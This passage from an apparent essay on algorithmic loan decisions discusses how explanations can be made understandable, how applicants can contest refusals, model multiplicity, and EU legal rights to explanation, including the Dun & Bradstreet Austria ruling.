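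Some requirements are the same for everyone. Anything the person will rely on has to be true, even if it is only the statement that someone checked the file. They also need to know what the explanation does not cover, so that they don't take a reason for this refusal as a promise about the next application. And they need somewhere to take their questions. Leslie and Briggs ask for a "designated and capable human point of contact", which is most valuable to people who did not understand the letter.

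### Whether a simplified account can be true enough

An explanation short enough for an applicant to use has to simplify, and a simplified explanation of a black-box model is usually false in some respect. Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong" and that people should use interpretable models instead for high-stakes decisions.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies that science does not insist on strict truth either. Scientists learn a great deal from idealisations, which are deliberate distortions such as a frictionless surface. Fleisher applies the same idea to explanation tools in *Idealization and Explainable AI*. He argues that a good explanation enables people to understand why a system made a decision, and that a simplified model can do this by representing the original in idealised form.

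The London Underground map is an idealisation that distorts distances but gets the order of the stations right, so passengers can safely use it to change trains but not to judge how far they would have to walk. The Shapley values for the loan, −0.10 for debt and −0.08 for income, also have safe and unsafe uses. An applicant may read them as separate effects that add up, which is false of the model, but this mistake is harmless if they only want to know whether debt and income both counted against them.

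Simplifying the explanation matters more if the loan applicant plans to clear the debt, because two models can produce the same Shapley values and still differ in whether clearing the debt alone would lead to approval. A simplification is therefore acceptable if the conclusions the applicant will draw would still hold without it. The lender has to find out what those conclusions are, since the applicant can't tell which parts of the explanation to distrust.

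Some philosophers object that all the understanding an idealisation provides comes from its true parts, and that the false parts are merely convenient. This dispute makes little difference to the officer, who has to get the relevant parts right on either view.

Babic and colleagues make the more damaging objection that explanation tools generally add little to anyone's understanding of how a model works, because they build substitute models that rationalise individual predictions. This is a good reason not to tell applicants that they now understand the model. But an applicant whose debt figure was wrong needs to know only whether the error affected the decision, and rerunning the model with the correct figure answers that.

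Sullivan's framework is meant to separate successful idealisations from deceptive explanations. She concludes that the leading attribution and counterfactual methods currently fall short, though she suggests remedies.

### Whether applicants know enough statistics

Even a true account is no use to someone who cannot interpret it. Grote and Paulo think that this is the usual situation. As Huang and Grote summarise it, their argument runs roughly as follows:

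1. To make real use of an explanation of an algorithmic decision, people must interpret it correctly and grasp the logic behind the decision.
2. Doing so takes both statistical literacy and knowledge of the field.
3. Institutions cannot presuppose that laypeople have these.

*Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* defines statistical literacy as the knowledge people need to understand and critically evaluate statistical results when making decisions based on them. If affected people need this literacy to understand an explanation, most explanations will be of little use to them. Such literacy is a lot to ask of a loan applicant, given that few of the data scientists in the study by Kaur and colleagues could accurately describe what their tools' charts showed.

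*A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) reports that users often fundamentally misunderstand how algorithmic systems work. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, explanation tools produce output for developers that is alien to people without machine learning experience.

In *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025), researchers had developers write explanations for end users under a policy that required the explanations to be clear and accessible. The researchers judged almost all of them likely to be incomprehensible to those users. Of the explanations meant for patients, 22% relied on unexplained medical terms such as "microaneurysms". The problem is at least as much how the explanations were written as what readers can understand, since a patient who has never heard of microaneurysms may well understand "tiny bulges in the blood vessels of your eye".

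The first premise is the easiest to dispute. Wachter and colleagues argue that explaining a decision need not depend on the public understanding how algorithmic systems work. An applicant can spot a wrong debt figure without knowing any statistics. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation* (2024) responds that a complex algorithm does not automatically rule out a meaningful explanation.

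Huang and Grote add that counterfactual explanations are intuitive, since children learn sometime between the ages of five and twelve to reason about how past events might have gone differently. But it is easier to understand the sentence "With less debt you would have got the loan" than to know what it implies about applying again next year. In Cau and Spano's loan experiment, adults found counterfactuals harder to understand than Shapley values.

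Grote and Paulo's argument is stronger for tasks that do require statistics, such as judging whether "30 in every 100" comes from a suitable comparison group. The best reply is that applicants do not have to manage alone. Huang and Grote suggest giving them case workers with legal, statistical and domain expertise. They compare the applicant to a patient with unexplained headaches, who knows their own habits but not which ones matter, and needs a doctor to ask the right questions. A debt adviser might ask why an applicant's income was low and learn about a nursing course that the applicant had not thought worth mentioning.

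On this view, the applicant and the adviser together need to understand enough. The adviser can assess the lender's figures, and the applicant can say whether they match their circumstances. This standard seems sensible, and people already handle tax and surgery this way. But the adviser has to work for the applicant, and the loan officer does not. The applicant also needs to understand enough to know that advice would be worth getting.

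*Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) points out that very few people have used their existing right to ask organisations for the data held on them, and that legal aid is generally lacking. Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *Can large language models help solve the cost problem*, consider a cheaper source of help. A language model could answer an applicant's questions at any hour, but someone would have to check its answers against the lender's records, because some models often say a factor counted in the applicant's favour when it counted against them, or the reverse.

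Grote and Paulo prefer a system like the one for medicines, in which independent institutions establish that a model is safe. But certifying the model would not correct a wrong debt figure in an applicant's file.

### Measuring understanding

Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, argue that researchers should define understanding by what it enables people to do. This makes it possible to test. For the loan, an evaluator could set applicants several kinds of task:

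| Task | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | "What debt figure did the lender use?" | Applicants can copy the answer from the letter |
| Predicting outputs | "Did the model approve this other applicant?" | Guessing the more common answer can score well |
| Counterfactual questions | "With the reference income and the same debt, would you have got the loan?" | A correct answer does not show that the applicant knows why the rule exists |
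| Choosing a next step | "One figure in your file is wrong. What would you do?" | The answer also depends on confidence and experience |

If the model refused eight of the ten people in a prediction task, someone who answers "refused" every time scores 80% without understanding anything. The evaluator should report results for approvals and refusals separately, and compare both with the results of people who saw the decision but no explanation.

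Questions that the explanation cannot answer are also worth including in the test. An applicant who has read one counterfactual should reply "I can't tell" when asked whether the same change will be enough in two years. A confident yes suggests that they have read the counterfactual as a promise, a mistake that a test with only answerable questions would miss.

Asking people whether they understand is much less informative. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 participants. Jargon could make scientific explanations more satisfying even though it made them harder to understand, because people assumed that the unfamiliar terms filled gaps. A lender that surveyed applicants might therefore find that "adverse utilisation profile" satisfied them more than "you were using most of your available credit".

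Participants who read jargon but could not reproduce it in their own explanations were especially bad at predicting how good others would find those explanations. An officer can therefore ask the applicant to explain in their own words why the lender refused the loan. Any gap in the applicant's understanding then becomes obvious to both of them while there is still time to fill it.

### Perceived fairness

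Researchers also ask people whether a decision was fair, or whether they were told enough about it. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work. In one experiment it describes, groups of non-experts each read one of five styles of explanation, including similar cases, the influence of each input, the changes that would alter the result, and the findings of an audit. Explanations generally improved understanding, but judgements of fairness depended more on whether the outcome was favourable than on the style of explanation.

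*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018) reports three experiments on decisions such as loans and insurance quotes. The style of explanation mattered mainly to people who saw several styles and could compare them, but real applicants normally see only one. The paper also cites earlier research in which explanations reduced trust when people thought the explanations lacked detail.

Fairness ratings are therefore a poor measure of whether an account was sufficient. Approved applicants may call a letter fair even if it explains nothing, while refused applicants may resent an excellent account. Comparing only refused applicants with one another would remove much of this distortion, but the evaluator would still need to test what they had understood. Low ratings are still worth investigating, because in a study of candidate shortlisting that Rasel and colleagues cite, people rated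 the process as fairer when the researchers had made the algorithm fairer. Rewriting the letter until the ratings improve would be the wrong response.

### Starting with the most disadvantaged

Leslie tells teams to identify the most vulnerable people a system affects, to ask how their social, cultural and educational backgrounds influence their ability to interpret an explanation, and to start with the needs of the most disadvantaged. He thinks teams cannot otherwise set an acceptable baseline. An explanation that only a specialist can follow is not what he calls "cognitively equitable", even if it is accurate.

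An average score can hide poor understanding in one group. Suppose 80 of a lender's 100 test applicants read official letters easily, and 90% of them pass a comprehension test. Of the other 20, who find such letters difficult, only 40% pass. The overall pass rate is (72 + 8) / 100 = 80%, even though most of those 20 have not understood why the lender refused them. On Leslie's approach, the lender should report the 40% figure.

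The people who struggle with the letter may also be less inclined to question it. *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* surveyed 1,921 people from 20 countries and found that those with higher statistical literacy trusted algorithms less in high-stakes situations. This is only an association, and trusting algorithms in general is different from accepting a particular refusal. But a lender should not assume that its less confident applicants are satisfied because they are silent.

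An account simple enough for everyone may leave out what a debt adviser needs, so the baseline should be treated as a minimum. In industry discussions that the ICO held after the juries, some participants proposed a hierarchy of explanations so that people could choose the level of detail most useful to them. The lender could put the figures, the main reasons and a contact on the first page, and provide the scores for other combinations and the error rates on request. The first page still has to be enough to act on, because the people with the least help are probably the least likely to ask for more.

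The most disadvantaged people also face different obstacles. Plain English helps someone who struggles to read but not someone who reads only Bengali, and a phone line helps neither if it is open only while they are at work. A lender can find such obstacles by testing its letters on people who face them, and by having the officer go through the reasons in person with anyone who can't understand the letter.

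## Whether the affected person can challenge the decision

A loan applicant can understand why they were refused and still have no way to show that the refusal is wrong. Suppose the lender's letter gives high debt as the main reason. If the applicant cannot see the debt figure, test a corrected one or get anyone to reconsider, they have only the lender's word that the reason is true. This makes the explanation a weaker justification, because the applicant knows many of the facts that could rebut it, and a lender that never hears those facts does not know whether they undermine its reasons.

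### Contestability and recourse

Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a past decision be revoked. Recourse, by contrast, concerns the next decision. An applicant who is told to "clear £8,000 of debt and apply again" is offered recourse on the assumption that the refusal was correct, whereas someone who contests the refusal thinks it was a mistake.

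Advice on reapplying should name things the applicant can change, such as savings, but grounds for a challenge often involve things they cannot change, such as ethnicity or age, which the lender may have no right to use. The lender also has more reason to give good advice than to help applicants find its mistakes. A letter that contains only advice can mislead someone who was wrongly refused, because it implies that the applicant is the one who has to change.

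Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) argue in *Conceptualising Contestability* that, besides information, people need a way to challenge a decision and a process for reviewing it. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, lists five ways a challenge can fail: a person may get no reasons, reasons but no evidence to check them against, evidence but no forum, a forum with no standards, or a successful challenge that changes nothing. Most explanation tools address only the lack of reasons.

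Stewart also surveyed 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among those that had ended, challengers who obtained evidence about the system won 101 of 109, while those who did not won one of 11. Four challengers received detailed explanations but no such evidence, and all four lost. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, so these figures do not show that access to evidence wins cases. The coding also favours a link between access and winning. In borderline cases, Stewart counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, so a strong case was more likely to be counted as having access.

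### What it means for a decision to be correct

Freiesleben, Meding and König set out formally what a challenge has to show in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They hold the lender to its own aims and leave aside whether those aims are good. Writing 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, they distinguish three decisions:

- Normatively correct: d* = y
- Epistemically correct: d(x) = 1 if p(x) ≥ τ, otherwise 0
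- Actual: d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) ≥ τ, otherwise 0

Here y is 1 if the applicant would repay, x is the applicant's true features, p(x) is the proportion of people with those features who repay, and τ is the lender's threshold. Of these, the lender knows only τ. It uses the features in its file, x̃, in place of x, and its model's estimate, p̂, in place of p.

Suppose the score of 0.42 estimates the probability that the applicant will make every payment on time, and 47% of people with the same features actually do so. The score is too low, but the refusal is epistemically correct because 0.47 is still below the threshold of 0.50. The refusal is normatively incorrect if this applicant is one of the 47%. If the real proportion were 55%, the refusal would be epistemically incorrect whether or not this applicant would have paid on time.

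Freiesleben and colleagues then rank the errors a challenger might show, from the strongest grounds for reversal to the weakest:

| Level | What is wrong | What can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudges what this person would do | Neglected evidence that overrides the decision |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision misjudges what this person's features warrant | Wrong feature values, or equally good models that disagree |
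| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about some similar case | A counterfactual or anchor that conflicts with a sound intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for some similar case | A LIME result that conflicts with a sound intuition |

If the file is accurate, epistemic contestability implies both of the levels below it, but neither level implies epistemic contestability. Normative contestability is separate, because refusing a loan can be normatively incorrect even when the model has no fault. For example, an applicant whose whole file points to default may win the lottery and be able to repay.

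### Why a strange explanation does not overturn a refusal

Many scholars expect explanations to help people contest decisions because a strange explanation suggests a mistake. For example, Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on the German Credit data, and it refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 Deutschmarks but would have accepted the same person asking for 1,382. LIME also gave the loan amount a positive weight, which implies that asking for more money makes someone a better risk.

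To give such objections their best chance, the researchers assume that the intuition behind the applicant's counterfactual is right, and that two very similar people should get the same decision (continuity). If continuity holds here and the model treats the two cases differently, it must be wrong about one of them, but the mistake may be the approval.

In a version of their counterexample, an applicant has a single feature x between 0 and 1, and the true probability of repayment equals x. The model estimates this probability as 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise. The threshold is 0.5.

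| x | True probability | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (the applicant) | 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 (the counterfactual) | 0.26 | 0.52 | Refuse | Approve |

The applicant learns that a tiny difference would have secured the loan and reasonably suspects an error. The model's error, however, was approving the other person at 0.26. If the lender corrected the model, the lender would refuse that person too, and the applicant would still have no loan.

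LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. The relevant intuition is monotonicity, for example that more income should never make repayment less likely. If LIME gives income a negative weight, the model's estimate may fall as income rises, or LIME may fit the model badly. Freiesleben and colleagues rule out a bad fit by requiring LIME's mean squared error to be smaller than the variance of income's term in the formula. Even then, the wrong slope may not affect any decision. In the model above, the estimate falls from 1.0 to 0.6 as x rises from 0.5 to 0.7, when it should rise, yet the model correctly approves everyone in that range.

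With an anchor, the relevant intuition is that certain facts are reason enough for a decision. Suppose the tool's rule for refusal is "income below £18,000 and debt above £12,000", with 95% precision, and the applicant believes that ten years of punctual payments should always be enough for approval. If that belief is right, and more than 5% of the similar cases the tool samples both fit the rule and have ten years of punctual payments, the model must be wrongly refusing some of those people. An applicant with the same payment record could also conclude that their own refusal is wrong, but they would need only their belief about punctual payments to do so, not the anchor.

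A strange explanation may still be enough to start an inquiry. Huang and Grote distinguish the standard for triggering a review from the standard for overturning a decision. Their definition of contestability requires only the first, which a serious possibility of error meets. A single oddity is weak evidence, since nearly every model is wrong somewhere, but the applicant is only asking an officer to reread a file. The oddity may matter more to the lender than to the applicant. The decision tree in the German Credit example was right 68% of the time on data in which 70% of applicants were good risks, so approving everyone would have been right more often.

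### Which mistakes a counterfactual can expose

The theorems above concern accuracy, and Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave discrimination aside. Huang and Grote think a counterfactual can be powerful evidence in discrimination cases. If the applicant would have got the loan had they been white, with everything else the same, that fact alone may be enough to require a reversal, even if the model predicts repayment well. The change of race need not be the smallest change that would have produced an approval, so a lender cannot defend itself by pointing out that slightly more income would also have worked.

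In other cases, the affected person needs more than the counterfactual to challenge the decision. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and sued over personality tests that employers used to screen applicants for low-skilled jobs. His complaint could succeed only if a better test result would have got him an interview. He also had to show that his disorder explained his result and did not affect how well he did the work. He had reports from previous jobs to support the second point. Another applicant with the same test result and the same counterfactual might have had no such reports.

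Finding the right counterfactual is difficult because features can matter in combination. A model might reject a black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. With n suspect features, each with one alternative value, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to try, which is 7 for three features and 1,023 for ten.

Counterfactuals are less helpful when a generally sound pattern does not fit the person. In a hypothetical case, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, who is vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual is that his predicted risk would be lower if he were not vegan. This looks sensible because vegan diets often contain little iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. He can use the counterfactual to challenge the prediction only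 if he or someone advising him knows enough medicine to see why the pattern does not apply to him.

Counterfactuals are a poor way to find errors in the data. Aisha, another invented applicant, cannot get a mortgage because the bank has her debt-to-income ratio wrong. A counterfactual would reveal this only if it happened to mention that ratio and gave a figure she already met. Showing her the file would be quicker and would also reveal any other errors in it.

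### Evidence against this particular refusal

Correcting a wrong figure is the clearest way to contest a refusal. Suppose bank statements prove that the applicant owes £9,000, not the £12,000 on file, and the corrected figure raises the score from 0.42 to 0.51. Under its own rule, the lender should now approve the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues prove this assuming that the model's decisions are epistemically correct. The lender could reject that assumption only by doubting its own model, which would also undermine the refusal. If the corrected score were 0.46, the lender would still have to fix the record, but the mistake would not be grounds for approval.

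The applicant may instead accept every figure in the file and point to something missing from it, such as proof that a large debt will be cleared next month. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence if considering it would change the correct decision. They rely on the principle that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. They also prove that adding features to an ideal predictor does not increase its wrong decisions on average.

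That theorem assumes that the lender knows the extra facts about everyone, but an applicant will usually volunteer only the favourable ones. Someone who proves that one debt is about to disappear may not mention a new one. The officer should ask about related facts that could weaken the applicant's case.

The lender also has no model that includes the new fact, so rerunning the existing one would not help. The applicant has to argue that the fact changes the probability of repayment enough to matter, and the officer has to judge that argument.

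### When equally good models disagree

A lender that retrains its model with different random settings, or on a slightly different sample of past borrowers, will get a different model. The new model may be just as accurate overall but make mistakes about different people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, and they call the collection of comparably good models a Rashomon set.

Suppose the lender trains 200 such models, and 130 refuse the applicant while 70 approve. Whichever decision the applicant's features warrant, at least 70 of the 200 models get it wrong. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, express this as a conflict ratio:

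c(x) = min(n₁, n₀) / (n₁ + n₀)

Here n₁ models approve and n₀ refuse. The ratio is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. For this applicant it is 70 / 200 = 0.35.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the smaller share is a lower limit on the probability that a model drawn at random from the lender's process decides the case wrongly. This limit applies to the process that produces the models, not to the one model the lender has already picked, so it does not show that there is at least a 35% chance that this applicant was wrongly refused. Even if all 200 models agreed on the refusal, it could still be wrong, because they might all have learned from the same flawed records.

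If the scores behind the votes all lie between 0.48 and 0.52, the applicant is close to the threshold, as some people will be wherever it is set. If they range from 0.20 to 0.80, the lender can tell very little from its data about people like this applicant, so it has a much stronger reason to look for more evidence before refusing.

#### How common disagreement is

Lenders can measure how much models disagree without training thousands of them, as long as the models are varied. Frohnapfel and colleagues tested this on artificial data designed so that half of the cases could go either way. Training 10,000 models on the same sample missed much of the conflict, while training 200 on resampled data revealed most of it. On COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, 500 simple decision trees produced conflicting predictions for about 48% of people. An exhaustive search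 that found over two million trees raised this only to 52%.

These percentages count everyone about whom even one model disagrees with the rest, so they do not mean that half of all predictions are random. They also depend on which models count as equally good. In two of their other experiments, Frohnapfel and colleagues included models up to 10 percentage points less accurate than the best one. A lender could reasonably reply that it had no duty to consult a model that much less accurate than its own. Freiesleben and colleagues instead include models that come from the same selection process and meet the same performance standard.

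#### Whether disagreement should overturn the refusal

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites Black and colleagues, who describe a "crisis of justifiability" when one model rejects a loan application that an equally accurate model would approve. The lender then cannot claim that its evidence required the rejection, only that the model it happened to choose produced it.

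*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports Creel and Hellman's argument that an isolated arbitrary decision is not a moral problem in itself unless some other right makes it one. An applicant who can try five lenders with five different models may lose little from one arbitrary refusal, but if all five lenders use the same model, the applicant can't get a loan from any of them.

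Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, argue that the lender can resolve most disagreement between models. If two models give many people substantially different scores, data on those people will show that at least one model is wrong. Suppose one model gives a group of 1,000 applicants an average probability of paying on time of 0.42, and another gives them 0.60. If 58% of them pay on time, the first model's scores for the group are too low by an average of 0.16, and adding 0.16 to them makes the model more accurate. Repeating such corrections makes the models agree about nearly everyone.

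The method has drawbacks for lending. The lender has no repayment records for the people it refused, and they are the people who would dispute a refusal. The corrected model may also belong to a different class from the original, so a lender that started with a readable scorecard could end up with a model that is harder to explain. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (2024) gives an example in which reconciling the probabilities leads to worse decisions.

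Roth and colleagues suggest sending the cases that remain in dispute to experts or giving the person the benefit of the doubt. An institution can do this if only 1% of cases are left, but it could hardly do so if one dissenting model out of 500 were enough to put a case in dispute and half of its cases qualified.

Review by a person is the better general response, and Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend it for cases with high conflict. Members of the public seem to agree. In *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024) surveyed laypeople about what should happen when two equally good models give different answers. Respondents preferred to have a human expert decide, strongly opposed keeping the original model's answer, and liked random choice least. In the loan case, the officer would have good reason to seek further evidence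 and should not treat the 0.42 as decisive. But since 130 of the 200 models still produce a refusal, the difference alone does not show that the applicant should get the loan.

### Letting applicants ask their own questions

A lender that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can leave out the embarrassing ones. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting affected people submit a limited number of altered inputs themselves and see how the decision changes. Case workers would help them choose what to try. The lender could also publish a short document listing the features that most affect the model's output on average.

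Stewart describes a similar scheme in more detail. Someone who receives an adverse decision would have 30 days to request access, and could then submit up to 50 queries to the version of the model that made the decision. They would see scores but not the model's internals. In Stewart's example, an employer's system rejects Maria, who is 58. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 lifts her score above the pass mark. That result would give her grounds for an appeal in which the employer had to justify the difference, but it would not automatically reverse the rejection.

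#### Gaming and privacy

Applicants might use their queries to learn how to game the model. Some of what they learn would be harmless, since an applicant who learns that less debt helps and pays some off becomes more likely to repay. The greater risk to the lender is that applicants learn that moving a debt into a partner's name works just as well. Huang and Grote add that already privileged people can exploit such knowledge more easily. Enough queries could also let outsiders copy the model or infer private information from it.

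Stewart argues that 50 queries are too few to map a complex model. This is true for one person, but Stewart also wants applicants to share results to detect patterns of discrimination. If 100 applicants did so, they would have 5,000 queries between them. Regulators or civil society groups could pool the results without publishing them, which would keep most of the benefit.

Lenders can cheat too, by making the model behave better on test queries than on real applications. Stewart suggests that regulators run unannounced tests, with penalties for treating test queries differently.

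#### Cost

Stewart expects few people to use the scheme, because 200 million American consumers file about 8 million disputes a year over entries in their credit records, a rate of 4%. That comparison is too optimistic because most of those consumers have no recent refusal to dispute, and people who have just lost a loan or a job are likely to be far more interested in using the scheme.

Running a model 50 times costs little, but having a case worker advise people is expensive. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that training alternative models and answering every submission could be a burden, but argue that a right to contest is empty without this evidence. They question whether an organisation that cannot provide it should automate the decision at all. A lender can at least start with inexpensive steps, such as showing applicants their data and rerunning the model after a correction.

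#### The burden on the applicant

Any right that depends on the applicant's initiative will favour people with time and confidence. Lyons and colleagues describe a survey of social media users in which many who appealed against moderation decisions found no instructions for doing so or never got a reply. Behm knew about his disorder but may not have realised it was relevant to a personality test. A limit on queries makes it harder to challenge a decision, because an applicant who uses them on the wrong suspicions may find nothing and conclude that the decision was sound.

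Stewart proposes reducing the work with a standard set of 10 to 15 tests, run on request and reported to the applicant in plain language. These tests would cover common grounds of discrimination but would not reveal that this applicant's debt is £9,000. The lender could do more of the work by asking applicants to confirm their data before it decides, and by measuring disagreement among models without waiting for a complaint. Huang and Grote expect developers and institutions, not the people they score, to show that a model is reliable. It seems fair to make the lender responsible in the same way for checks that only it can run.

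### Explaining the process as well as the outcome

Some objections concern choices the lender made before the applicant applied. For example, the applicant might ask why the model treats a loan for a nursing course like any other debt. Neither repeated queries to the model nor a perfectly faithful list of the factors behind the score would answer that question.

Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, propose explanations that cover such choices, describing how and why developers chose the data, the target and the type of model. The lender might explain that its records did not distinguish between types of debt and that it considered this information too expensive to collect. The applicant or a debt adviser could then argue that saving this expense is a poor reason for treating future nurses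 as bad risks. This argument challenges how the lender has chosen to pursue its aims, whereas an applicant who points to wrong figures, overriding evidence or disagreement among models is holding the lender to those aims.

Such explanations are hard to produce. Developers may not notice that they made a choice, for example when they delete unusual records that mostly belong to a minority group. Several teams often settle a question together without recording why, and companies rarely reward staff for writing down their doubts. Yurrita and colleagues did not test their proposal with an experiment, so there is no evidence yet that affected people would understand these explanations or use them successfully. The lender may also describe its motives as selectively as it chooses counterfactuals, although records written at the time would make its account easier to check.

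Even a successful objection may come too late for the person who raises it, because collecting new data and retraining the model could take months. In the meantime, the officer can treat the nursing course as evidence the model did not use and decide whether it improves the applicant's prospects enough to approve the loan.

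## What the law requires an explanation to show

In the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom, a refused loan applicant may have a legal right to information about the decision. These rights differ in which decisions they cover and how much the lender must disclose, so a tool's output can satisfy one but not another.

### The €10 phone contract

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, concerns an Austrian customer, CK. A mobile phone operator refused her a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. The agency told CK her score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how the agency had arrived at the score. The agency told her nothing more, but the city authorities in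 Vienna declined to enforce the Austrian court's ruling.

The score also contradicted the refusal. It indicated that CK's credit standing was very good, while the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

CK went back to court, and the judges appointed an expert to work out what information the agency had to give her. The expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the other information. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether EU law required this much disclosure.

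#### The procedure actually applied

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them. The Court of Justice held that this is a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Its main purpose is to let the person give their view of the decision and contest it.

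A company has to say enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. The Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the case, adds that the person must also understand how the company used the data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. The company also cannot avoid giving an explanation by saying that its system is too complicated to explain.

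The expert's list would suit a scorecard, which gives a fixed number of points for each range of income or debt. An opaque model has no such points. Attributions look like points but change with the reference applicant, so a printout of 30 attributions would be as hard to read as a formula and less exact. A list of only the largest attributions is easier to read, but it may leave out data the lender used, and an attribution of zero does not prove that the model ignored a fact.

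Counterfactual explanations come closer to meeting the requirement, because the Court of Justice said the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The national court does not have to accept such an explanation, and a single counterfactual may not be enough. For example, "With the reference level of debt, you would have scored 0.55 and got the loan" leaves out income and everything else in the file. SHAP values cannot replace a counterfactual, because they do not show whether less debt would have secured the loan. The safest course for the lender would be to list the data it used and report how the score responded when it changed the most important figures, separately and together.

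The applicant can also ask for the figures themselves under the GDPR's general right of access to personal data, which applies however the lender made its decision. An applicant who owes £9,000 can use this right to discover that the lender has recorded the debt as £12,000, without any help from an interpretability tool.

#### An explanation of the wrong assessment

The words "actually applied" matter because of the contradiction in CK's case. The Court of Justice said that if the agency had produced a separate profile for the phone operator, CK was entitled to see it. The agency would also have to explain how it had reached that profile and why the result differed from the one it had reported to her.

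Faithfulness is therefore part of the legal standard as well as a technical goal. The ruling does not discuss interpretability tools, but a lender that explains its decisions using a simplified substitute for its model runs a similar risk. If the substitute would have approved an applicant whom the real model refused, the lender has explained an assessment it did not use.

CK could not have discovered such a mismatch if the agency had sent her a plausible account that fitted the refusal. The expert's list of other people's scores might have revealed the mismatch, but those people have a right to privacy, and the agency claimed that its method was a trade secret. If a company raises either objection, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice found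 that EU law does not allow an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

A lender or its software supplier therefore cannot end the dispute by calling the model's workings confidential. The ruling does not prescribe a test of the lender's explanation, but an authority that holds the disputed material is much better placed than the applicant to test it. American courts have sometimes been more willing to accept secrecy. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* notes that they accepted it for COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, where the decision had a separate rationale.

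### When an officer makes the final decision

CK's right under the GDPR concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. In the running example, a loan officer confirms or overrides each refusal, so the lender might argue that the right does not apply. Two later EU laws cover decisions in which a person takes part:

| Right | Decisions it covers | What the person can ask for | Start date |
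|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | The logic involved, and the significance and expected consequences of the processing | May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Assessments of creditworthiness that involve automated processing of personal data | The logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and effects on the decision | 20 November 2026 |
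| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on a high-risk system's output, with significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | The system's role in the procedure, and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, with doubts about its practical effect |

The lender's argument about the GDPR may fail anyway. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Because that score came from an outside agency, the reasoning may not apply directly to a lender's own model. But if officers confirm 995 of every 1,000 refusals within a minute, the lender will struggle to argue that a person decides. Records of how often officers override the score, and whether they have good reasons, would then be legal evidence as well as a measure of the tool.

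#### Consumer credit

This argument does not arise under the Consumer Credit Directive, which applies even if automated processing is only part of the assessment. An applicant can ask the lender for human intervention, which includes a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, a chance to give their view, and a review of the assessment and the decision.

The right is very new. EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023) lists 20 November 2025 as the deadline for member states to adopt national rules and 20 November 2026 as the date those rules start to apply. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) covers consumer credit of up to €100,000, including many "buy now, pay later" schemes. It excludes mortgages, which have their own directive, and leaves the GDPR in force, so some applicants can rely on both.

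An attribution partly explains the logic of the assessment. It does not explain the effect on the decision, because −0.10 for debt means little to someone who does not know that the threshold is 0.50 or what the officer did with the score. A counterfactual that includes the decision explains that effect better. Neither covers the "risks" of automated processing. The directive does not specify what a lender must say about these risks, but a sensible answer would include how often scores close to the applicant's are wrong. That error rate comes from validation records, not from the tool.

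#### The AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets its strictest rules for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, includes credit scoring and CV-sorting software among its examples.

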